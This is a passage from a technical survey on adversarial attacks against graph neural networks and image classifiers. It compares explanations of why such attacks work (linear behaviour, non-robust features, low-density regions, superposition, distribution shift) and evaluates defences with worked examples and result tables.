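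Most of the improvement comes from the objective. A search that uses cross-entropy does much less damage than PRBCD, and replacing cross-entropy with accuracy lowers the GCN's accuracy by a further 25 points at a 5% budget. This supports the argument behind GraD, at least for evasion. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, because PRBCD already uses a margin loss that gives little weight to clearly misclassified nodes, and EvA was only slightly weaker when it used a margin loss too. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the attack even though much better solutions exist. PRBCD hardly benefited from more computing time or memory, whereas EvA kept improving.

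Attacks on single nodes support the same conclusion. PRBCD was more successful than EvA when only one edge could be changed, but EvA was more successful with two or more. This would be expected if gradients don't capture how edge changes interact. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed against 16 nodes and EvA against 2.

EvA's advantage varies by setting. In a transductive test on the same graph, EvA, PRBCD and a variant of PRBCD left a GCN with 58.7–60.8% accuracy at a 15% budget and 56.1–57.4% at 20%. On the much larger graph ogbn-arxiv, plain EvA did slightly less harm than PRBCD at a 1% budget, leaving accuracy at 66.9% compared with 66.3%. A graph this large has so many possible edges that random changes rarely include effective ones. EvA became much stronger only when Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the test nodes into groups and attacked one group after another, which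 lowered accuracy to 61.1%. The same division made PRBCD stronger.

These experiments concern evasion, where testing a list of flips takes one run of a trained model. In poisoning, each test would require training a model on the altered graph. With the settings above, that would mean about 512,000 training runs, while MetaAttack needs 253 to change 5% of Cora's edges. For each of MetaAttack's runs, the meta-gradient estimates the effect of all 3.1 million possible flips, including any effect through training. An attacker can avoid this work with a rule of thumb, as the heuristic of Li and colleagues does on Citeseer, but searching by trial and error would take much more computation for poisoning than for evasion.

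## Explanations of test-time attacks on image classifiers

Evasion attacks on image classifiers are simpler than attacks on graphs. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel better than the effect of changing an edge. Each image has its own budget and no neighbours, so links between unlike nodes and crowding around training nodes can't explain the damage. Gradient-based changes still do far more harm than random ones. An image altered to fool one model also often fools another with a different architecture or training data.

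### The linear account

Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues instead that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output.

Take a linear classifier with the score w·x + b, and let the attacker change each of the n inputs by at most ε. The score falls furthest if every input moves by ε against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by

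ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. No input ever moves by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with n.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the change in the score averages zero with a standard deviation of ε√(Σwᵢ²). When all the weights are equally large, the attacker therefore moves the score √n times as far as typical random noise does. That factor is 28 for a 784-pixel image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

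The score of a clean image also grows with n, but this doesn't protect the classifier. In an invented example, each of 784 pixels averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, measured in standard deviations of that pixel, with independent noise. A single pixel identifies the class only 54% of the time. The sum of all the pixels averages 78.4 in the first class with a standard deviation of 28, so its sign is right 99.7% of the time. Moving every pixel by 0.2 toward the other class changes the average sum to −78.4 and reduces accuracy to 0.3%, while moving each pixel by 0.2 in a random direction leaves accuracy at 99.7%. The classifier is accurate because it adds up hundreds of weak signals, and the attacker can reverse each of them with a change much smaller than the pixel's ordinary variation.

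For a neural network, Goodfellow and his co-authors replace the weights with the gradient of the loss J with respect to the image. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

change = ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method raised the error on MNIST to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units. People can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error of 87.15%.

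The training experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size. A maxout network trained on images with random noise of the same size as the FGSM perturbation still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the type of noise. Training on FGSM images instead reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction, so training on it does little to help a network resist the attack.

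According to the linear account, adversarial images transfer between models because different models learn similar weights for the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with images made to fool a maxout network. When the images also fooled a linear classifier, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored prototype, did so 54.3% of the time when it was fooled. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the transfer, but not all of it. Averaging over models gave little protection, as an ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 87.9% of images made to fool just one of its members.

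*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed a rival to the linear account but still described the linear account as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this account directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper computed exactly where the pieces begin and end along the line from an image to its altered version. The two images usually lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. This refutes the strict version of the account, in which the network is a single linear function around each image. It counts less against the weaker claim that small effects add up, because a function can have many slight bends and still rise steadily.

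### Predictive but fragile features

The linear account doesn't explain why a model would put weight on signals that are so easy to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these signals are real regularities in the data, and that training rewards a model for using any regularity that predicts the label.

They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

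E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

so that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if the agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Each pixel in the example above is a useful feature, with ρ of about 0.1, but it is non-robust because a change of 0.2 lowers the agreement to about −0.1.

They also analyse two normally distributed classes, where the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The limit on the attacker's changes is the same in every direction, but the classifier gives more weight to directions along which the data vary less. Suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better predictor, and the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first.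 With both features, the classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but an attack that moves each input by a distance of 0.2 reduces that to 9%. Dropping the second feature lowers accuracy on clean data to 84% but makes the classifier more robust, since the same attack reduces its accuracy only to 79%.

The main experiment trains a model on adversarially altered real images to test whether the alterations carry such features. Unlike poisoning, this training is not meant to harm the model.

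1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns every class to another one.
3. Alter the image slightly, using the gradient, until the classifier puts it in the target class. To a person it looks the same as before.
4. Label the image with the target class, train a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

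The table shows the percentage of test images that the new classifier got right. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of a large photograph collection, with the subset's images grouped into broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, targets by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

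Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, but the model in the last row scored 43.7%. If the rule turns dogs into cats, every altered dog is labeled "cat", and a model that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats. The model that scored 43.7% must therefore have relied on something in the tiny alterations that also occurs in real cats.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing mainly the features used by a robust model, which had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). To replace each original image, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust model's last hidden layer as the original. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attacks. When they built the set from an ordinary model instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost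 no resistance. This suggests that the training data determine much of the vulnerability.

On this view, attacks transfer because different models learn the same fragile features. To test this, the same team trained five architectures on the dataset with fixed-rule targets. The original model's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this dataset.

### Objections to fragile features

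In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial images that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than any regularity in the data. These images don't transfer to other models, and a new model can't learn the task from them. Ilyas et al. accept that such images exist. They reply that fragile features alone keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use, and that their explanation of transfer predicts that Nakkiran's images won't transfer. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim from all adversarial examples to those that carry useful features.

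Another objection is that the alterations may contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy that a model reached with random targets. This objection applies much less to the set with fixed-rule targets, because the visible features there point strongly to the wrong class.

Goh also showed, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that the definitions allow some odd cases. One is the sum of a robust, useful feature and a useless one that an attacker can easily change. The sum counts as useful because it still agrees with the label on average, and as non-robust because an attacker can reverse that agreement, but its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this but point to the experiment, since a model trained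 on features of this kind wouldn't do well on real images. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that the comments had helped refine their understanding.

Later work examined what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns peculiar to the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied a harder test than classification accuracy. If fragile features are as useful as natural ones, a model should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The paper concluded that it cannot, so a feature can evidently help a great deal in one kind of training without being useful in general.

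The explanation of transfer has also been challenged. Attacks transfer better from a surrogate when its training is stopped early, and a common explanation is that models learn non-robust features late in training. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon found that early stopping also helps when the surrogate learns from data with non-robust features, and they attribute the benefit to training dynamics instead. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) returns to Nakkiran's distinction and separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights.

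### Regions where data are scarce

Goodfellow and his co-authors noticed in 2014 that networks behave sensibly only close to their training data. A maxout network assigned 98.35% of their random-noise images to some digit with a probability above one half. Zhu, Sun and Li (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, based an explanation of transfer on this kind of weakness. They found that some images fool several models when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial versions of these images transfer especially well. They suggest that these images lie where the true distribution has low density, so every model has had little training there. If so, an attack should transfer best when it moves an image towards such a region.

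The direction that lowers the density fastest, as *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) restates it, is −∇ₓ log p(x,y), where p(x,y) is the true joint density of images and labels. Splitting the density shows what this adds to an ordinary attack:

−∇ₓ log p(x,y) = −∇ₓ log p(y|x) − ∇ₓ log p(x).

An ordinary cross-entropy attack follows the model's estimate of the first term, which makes the correct label less probable. Following the second term moves the input towards images that are rare in any class.

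Suppose that, in two dimensions, class A is centred on (1, 0) and class B on (−1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so only the first coordinate distinguishes them. For an image of class A at (0.5, 1), an attack on the ideal classifier lowers the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Class A's density falls fastest in the direction (−0.5, 1), which points straight away from the class's centre and mostly along the second coordinate. Movement along the second coordinate has no effect on an ideal classifier, and it helps an attack only if real models make mistakes where they have seen few examples, as the hypothesis assumes.

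The true density of photographs is unknown. Zhu, Sun and Li therefore use score matching, a technique for fitting the gradient of a log density from samples alone, to adjust the surrogate so that its own attack direction lines up better with the falling density. They make two adjustments:

- They replace the ReLU function, max(0, z), whose slope jumps at zero, with the smooth Softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ).
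- They reduce the influence of the later layers by changing the weights in the network's residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input.

The attacker then computes an ordinary gradient attack on the adjusted surrogate and uses the resulting images against other models. This method, called Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, reportedly improved transfer in every case tested and did better than the best earlier methods.

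That success supports the method more than it supports the explanation. An image that a little noise can push into another class may lie close to the boundary between classes, where several models would be easy to fool whatever the data density. Smoothing the surrogate may also improve transfer for other reasons. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) describes the method as producing images further outside the data distribution, but links its success to weaker interactions within the perturbation. An interaction is the difference between the effect of changing two parts of an image together and the sum of the effects of changing each part alone. That explanation is closer to the linear account than to one based on density.

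*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) extended the approach to targeted attacks. Moving an image out of its original distribution makes it hard for any model to classify correctly, and moving it into the target class's distribution leads different models to the same wrong answer. Since targeted attacks move images toward a region that contains data, low density can't fully explain why attacks transfer between models.

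### What "distribution" means in each account

Ilyas and his co-authors use "distribution" to mean the common source of training and test images. Fragile features predict the label equally well in both sets, which is why an ordinary model does well on clean test data. The model is vulnerable before any attack, even if training and test data do not differ. Zhu, Sun and Li instead use the word to mean a density over possible images, and their explanation depends on how low that density is at the point to which the attack moves an image.

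A third meaning appears in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025). The paper treats an attack as sampling from the product of two distributions, one favouring images close in meaning to the original and one favouring images that the victim misclassifies. The second distribution depends on the victim, so an image with high density under one classifier's distribution may have low density under another's, and then it transfers poorly. In the account of Zhu, Sun and Li, by contrast, low density under the true distribution makes transfer more likely.

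Li and colleagues' explanation for graphs concerns a gap between training nodes and test nodes. On graphs, a small training set gives the attacker an advantage. Image evasion offers no equivalent advantage, because each test image has its own budget and the attacker does not change the training images.

One can still apply their divergence to attacked images, comparing clean training images with altered test images class by class, but it doesn't always match the damage. For a model with fixed weights, the harm depends on how far the data move in the directions that the model uses. In the 784-pixel example, the divergence does agree with the damage when every pixel moves by 0.2 against its class, which gives ½ × 784 × 0.2² = 15.7, and when the pixels move by 0.2 with random signs, which gives about 0.3. If the attacker instead moves half of the pixels by 0.2 against the class and the other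 half by 0.2 in its favour, using the same pattern for every image, the divergence is again 15.7, but the sum of the pixels doesn't change and accuracy stays at 99.7%.

### Superposition

Since 2025, two groups have looked for the cause inside the network. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if these directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once, but it means that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

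A small invented network shows how an attacker can use this. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest input. The network has only two hidden units to represent the four classes, so it gives them the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, so the score of class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the score of class 2 is x₂ − x₄.

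| | Inputs | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | True class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80, 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked | 0.71, 0.69, 0.19, 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker moved every input by 0.09. Half of the effect comes from inputs 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. With four hidden units, each class could have its own direction and the scores would equal the inputs, so any change that altered the prediction would also alter the true class.

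Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser, so that fewer were active at once, increased both the networks' superposition and their vulnerability. With one type of attack, the correlation between the two was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, as in the example above. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

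Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in it. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM.

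Ilyas et al.'s account could explain the autoencoder result equally well. If adversarial training makes a model drop its fragile features, it has fewer features to represent, and superposition falls as a side effect. Telling the two explanations apart would require reducing superposition in a real classifier without changing its features, then attacking it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't do this and that other causes may contribute.

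Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They worked with a larger version of the four-input task. If W is the matrix that compresses the inputs and w_s and w_t are the directions of the original and the target class, the best change of a given length is proportional to

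Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. This match is expected because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The formula is also Goodfellow's rule with a limit on the total length of the change instead of on the change to each input. Superposition adds a reason for the weights to be sensitive to irrelevant inputs. When the hidden layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

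Stevinson and colleagues measured how often attacks transfer between networks as they varied how inputs occur together in the training data. With independent inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. With correlations across all the inputs, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. In this account, the data matter through how features occur together, not through the fragility of individual features. The same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

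They then trained vision transformers, a standard type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared the predicted and actual side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual effects for different layer widths, which are given as a share of the number of classes. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

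| Width of the narrow layer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 58.7 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 89.3 |

The prediction works best for networks that few people would use. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was strongest with a layer of two units, which also lowered accuracy by about 30 points. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 under strong weight decay, which compressed the representation to about six effective dimensions. The attacks also succeeded on the networks with weak weight decay, so overlap between the output classes can't explain their vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers might, but the features there are unknown and the prediction is much harder to test.

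## Does a larger shift cause the errors?

Theorem 4.1 shows that edges added around a small training set make the neighbourhoods of training and test nodes diverge. Li and colleagues infer that this divergence causes the errors. Zhan and Pei made a similar inference in 2022, when they wrote that such attacks break the assumption that training and test data come from one distribution. The theorem doesn't support this inference, because its proof doesn't involve a classifier. In the theorem's idealised graph, the attacked training nodes lead to the same classifier as before the attack for moderate budgets.

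### A shift that leaves the boundary in place

As before, the two classes have the mean features μ₀ and μ₁, and a share h of each node's k neighbours belong to its own class. The m = Δk/t neighbours that the attack adds to each training node raise the weight of the other class to

w = ((1 − h)k + m)/(k + 1 + m).

The community features of training nodes average (1 − w)μ₀ + wμ₁ in class 0 and wμ₀ + (1 − w)μ₁ in class 1. Adding the two and halving gives their midpoint, and subtracting the first from the second gives their difference:

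midpoint = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2, difference = (1 − 2w)(μ₁ − μ₀).

When two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the best classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the midpoint between their means. The boundary's tilt depends on the covariance and the direction from one mean to the other. The attack raises w, which changes the distance between the means but not their midpoint or that direction. It also divides the covariance by k + 1 + m instead of k + 1, which doesn't affect the tilt. So the two classes of training nodes move towards each other by equal amounts, and the ideal boundary between them stays where it was.

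This holds until w reaches one half. Beyond that point, the neighbourhoods of training nodes contain more of the other class than of their own, the difference changes sign, and the classifier swaps the two classes. The condition w > ½ means

(1 − h)k + m > (k + 1 + m)/2,

which simplifies to

m > 1 + (2h − 1)k.

Substituting Δk/t for m and multiplying by t/k gives the budget at which the classifier reverses:

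Δ > t(2h − 1 + 1/k).

With 10% training nodes, h = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.25), or 8.5% of the edges. The table shows the effect of continuing the attack past that point, again for a single feature and classes one standard deviation apart. The last column shows how many untouched test nodes a classifier gets right if it is ideal for the attacked training nodes.

| Budget | Weight of the other class | Divergence | Accuracy (%) |
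|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.000 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.169 | 77.6 |
| 8% | 0.49 | 0.321 | 77.6 |
| 9% | 0.51 | 0.371 | 22.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.420 | 22.4 |

The divergence almost doubles between 5% and 8%, but accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy then collapses between 8% and 9%, even though the divergence grows only a little. On the four-node graph, too, inserting the edge 1–3 made the model less confident but left every prediction correct.

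A smaller shift in a worse direction can do more harm. If the attacker uses one-way edges to give each class 0 training node two class 1 neighbours, and leaves the class 1 training nodes unchanged, the average divergence is 0.085, half of what the symmetric attack produces with a 5% budget. But the boundary moves from 50% to 66% of the way from μ₀ to μ₁, and accuracy falls to 76.1%. The larger symmetric shift didn't reduce accuracy at all. The drop here is small because the classes already overlap so much.

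### Small samples, more classes and chosen neighbours

The calculation assumes a classifier that knows the distribution of training nodes exactly. A real one has to estimate it from a few hundred nodes, and this changes the result a great deal. Take a simple classifier that uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights. Let there be d features with unit variance, n training nodes per class with independent neighbourhoods, and a total distance M between the classes. The cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the ideal ones is then roughly

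c = aM / √(a²M² + 2d/(n(k + 1 + m))), with a = 1 − 2w.

The second term under the root is the sampling noise, summed over all features. With M = 3, k = 4 and h = 0.8, accuracy on untouched test nodes is Φ(2.28c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 1,433 features, as in Cora, and 125 training nodes per class, a 5% attack lowers c from 0.69 to 0.31, which reduces accuracy from 94% to 76%. The attack shrinks the true difference between the classes to less than a third of its original length but leaves the noise nearly as large as before, so the direction of the estimated boundary is largely random. When 80% of the nodes are used for training, or 1,000 per class, the same budget lowers accuracy only from 98.4% to 98.3%.

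The symmetric attack can therefore do serious harm to a small training set, and the harm depends on its size much as Li and colleagues would expect. But a mismatch with the test nodes doesn't cause this harm. If the attacker also mixed the test nodes' neighbourhoods in exactly the same way, the divergence would vanish, yet accuracy would fall further, to 60%.

More classes make a reversal harder. With seven equally distant classes and new neighbours spread evenly over the six wrong ones, the boundaries again do not move. The classifier fails only when each training node gains more than 24 neighbours, compared with 3.4 for two classes. MetaAttack changes an average of 2.3 links per training node on Cora with a 10% budget. If an attacker always links a class to the same wrong class, slightly more than four new neighbours per training node are enough, and the boundaries with the other classes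 begin to move long before that.

Gradient attacks also choose their endpoints, so they need not be symmetric. They can concentrate on a few training nodes until those nodes resemble mislabelled examples, or pick neighbours whose features push the boundary to one side. The divergence measures only the size of the resulting shift, so an explanation of the damage must include the direction in which the training data move relative to the boundary.

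### Changing the test side

The same experiments might support a simpler explanation. Perhaps the attack works because the model learns from training nodes whose neighbourhoods contradict their labels, whatever has happened to the test nodes. Most attacks fit both this explanation and the shift explanation, since damaging only the training nodes also produces a shift between training and test nodes. Altering the test nodes in the same way would help distinguish the two explanations. It should reduce the errors if the shift causes them, but make no difference or increase them if the corrupted training nodes are the cause.

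Li and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this comparison. They took the edges that MetaAttack had placed between training and test nodes on Cora and Citeseer and made them one-way, so that either only the training node or only the test node received its new neighbour's features. Altering only the test nodes did much less damage than ordinary MetaAttack, so most of the damage passes through the training nodes, as both views predict. Altering only the training nodes did more damage than the ordinary attack, even though the test nodes now had cleaner neighbourhoods, and the shift view predicts this result while the simpler view doesn't.

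The result wasn't inevitable, because in the four-node graph the two-way edge is the most harmful. The edge between training node 1 and test node 4 raises the loss by 0.44, compared with 0.27 if only node 1 receives the new feature and 0.21 if only node 4 does. Li and colleagues' finding is therefore the best direct evidence that the mismatch matters. The contrast it covers is limited, though. With a 10% budget, MetaAttack places 442 edges between the training set and the roughly 2,240 other nodes, so at most a fifth of those nodes gain or lose a link to a training node. One-way edges also complicate the GCN's mixing weights, which depend on the number of neighbours at both ends, and the paper doesn't explain how neighbours were counted.

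Attacks made without knowledge of the data split remove the shift in a different way. If the victim draws the training nodes at random after the attack, training and test nodes are random samples from the same altered graph, so no attack can create a systematic difference between them, however unevenly it places its edges. This would explain why MetaAttack and PGD lost most of their strength when they worked from the wrong split, but the simpler view would explain it too. When 10% of the nodes are used for training, only about 25 of the 248 nodes the attacker assumes are in the training set are actually in it, so the attack neither shifts the training distribution nor corrupts many training nodes.

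Zhan and Pei designed BBGA (Black-Box Gradient Attack) for this situation. It has no labels, so it clusters the nodes and uses the clusters as provisional classes. It divides the nodes into five parts, treats each part in turn as the training set, adds up the five meta-gradients, and skips pairs of nodes whose scores vary too much between the parts. On Cora, the resulting changes did not fall disproportionately on the true training nodes. Zhan and Pei drew a new split before each training run and did not let any of the attacks link nodes with almost no words in common.

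With a 40% budget on Cora-ML, BBGA raised the GCN's error to 45.1%, compared with 30.8% for random insertions. On Cora the gap was much smaller, 29.0% against 25.8%. These budgets are very large. The random split rules out a systematic shift, so BBGA's lead over random insertions can't come from one, and gradients can evidently also be used to find edges that do harm without such a shift.

The results are similar at a more familiar budget. In 2024, Li and colleagues forced MetaAttack to spread its changes evenly over Cora and aimed DICE at the training nodes. The table gives the accuracy of a plain GCN, which is about 83.6% on the clean graph.

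| Budget | MetaAttack | MetaAttack, spread evenly | DICE, aimed at training nodes | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.4 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| 10% | 71.6 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| 15% | 66.4 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| 20% | 60.3 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 77.1 |

(The paper prints the second attack's loss of strength at 10% as 5.98 points, but the accuracies it reports give 3.98.) The evenly spread version of MetaAttack is weaker, but it still does 60% of the ordinary attack's damage with a 5% budget and about 70% with the larger budgets. It also does more damage than the aimed version of DICE at every budget. On these figures, the choice of which nodes to join matters more than the crowding.

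An even spread of changes doesn't guarantee zero divergence, because the attack may still choose worse neighbours for training nodes than for test nodes, and nobody measured the divergence. About a fifth of the changes also still touch training nodes. Zhan and Pei's version of MetaAttack that avoided training nodes altogether left accuracy at 75.0% with a 20% budget. If the two experiments are comparable, that fifth of the changes causes roughly half of the evenly spread attack's damage, which would make training nodes far more sensitive than others even when the changes are spread evenly.

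### Repairing the training side

If most of the damage comes through the training nodes, a defender can train on different ones. Zhan and Pei tested this on Cora with 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation, which is normally used only to tune the model. They removed MetaAttack's limit on changes to the distribution of edges per node, ran the attack against the usual training set, and then trained the GCN on the validation nodes instead. This raised accuracy from 71.6% to 81.2% with a 10% attack budget, and from 55.9% to 80.5% with a 20% budget.

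The swap left the graph's adversarial edges and heterophily unchanged, and the model still classified the same test nodes. Clean accuracy was about 83.6%, and the swap recovered 80% of the loss from that level at the smaller budget and almost 90% at the larger one. So the direct effect of the altered edges on the test nodes accounts for only a few percentage points of the loss, and the rest comes from what the model learned. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned badly because its training nodes were corrupted or because they no longer resembled the test nodes, since swapping in the validation nodes fixes both problems at once.

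Li and colleagues' pruning experiment has the same limitation and a further one. They applied two defences that remove or weaken edges between dissimilar nodes, Jaccard pruning and GNNGuard, first to the whole graph and then only around the training nodes. The table gives the results on Cora under MetaAttack, together with those of their own self-training defence.

| Defence | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
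|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GCN) | 83.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| Jaccard, whole graph | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Jaccard, training nodes only | 83.0 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| GNNGuard, whole graph | 78.5 | 78.0 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| GNNGuard, training nodes only | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| Self-training | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Restricting the defence to the training nodes helps in every column, including the one for the clean graph. Li and colleagues conclude that a defender should concentrate on the part of the graph that the attack targets, but the gains without an attack suggest another explanation. For GNNGuard, the gain is 4.1 points on the clean graph and between 3.1 and 3.9 points on the attacked ones, so all of it could come from keeping good edges around the test nodes. For Jaccard pruning, the gain is 1.2 points on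 the clean graph and at most 2.9 under attack, so the attack's location could explain a little of it.

The clean column offers a little evidence against the shift view. Pruning only around the training nodes makes their neighbourhoods differ from those of the test nodes, yet it gives higher accuracy than pruning the whole graph, which treats both alike. As in the two-class calculation, a difference between training and test neighbourhoods needn't hurt accuracy. Here, pruning presumably made the training neighbourhoods purer, which moves the classes apart without moving the boundary much.

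Self-training follows the distribution argument furthest. MetaAttack leaves the neighbourhoods of test nodes nearly clean when the training set is small, so Li and colleagues use those neighbourhoods for training:

1. Train an ordinary neural network on the labelled nodes' own features. It ignores the edges, so the attack can't affect it.
2. Let this network predict a class for the other nodes, and keep the 80 most confident predictions in each class.
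3. Train a new GCN on these nodes, with the predictions as labels.

With a 10% budget on Cora, the new GCN reaches 82.3% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a plain GCN, and recovers about 90% of what was lost. On Citeseer, its accuracy stays between 76.0% and 76.6% at every budget from 0% to 20%, while the plain GCN falls from 74.6% to 56.3%.

Again, both views predict this, because the method both makes training nodes resemble test nodes and discards the corrupted ones. It also more than doubles the training data, from 248 nodes to 560 (80 in each of seven classes). The small-sample calculation suggests that this could matter, and self-training beats the plain GCN by 1.8 points even on clean Citeseer. Cleaning the neighbourhoods works nearly as well as replacing the training nodes. STABLE, a competing defence that revises edges by comparing representations learned without labels, reaches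 80.5% on Cora with a 10% budget. With a 20% budget it reaches 77.8%, compared with 77.7% for self-training.

### Edges as outliers

In 2024, Li and colleagues extended the argument to evasion, where no training node can be the cause. They call the attacker's edges out-of-distribution, meaning that these edges differ from the graph's original ones. This is a property of individual edges, not the gap between training and test nodes, although their paper discusses both under the same name.

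Their defence, GOOD-AT, trains detectors to recognise such edges. It attacks the clean graph several times with PGD and trains each detector to distinguish one of the resulting sets of adversarial edges from the original edges. For each edge, a detector takes as input the features of the two nodes it joins and the GCN's outputs for them. When the model is in use, GOOD-AT deletes every edge that at least one detector flags. About 20 detectors gave the best results.

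Li and colleagues then tested their own defence with two attacks, assuming an attacker who knows the detectors. The first runs PGD as usual, but when it draws the final edges, it replaces any that a detector would flag. The second adds the detectors' average output to the attack's objective as a penalty. The table shows accuracy on Cora. Without an attack, the GCN with 20 detectors reaches 85.3%.

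| Attack and model | 3% | 9% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, plain GCN | 78.3 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary PGD, GOOD-AT | 84.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
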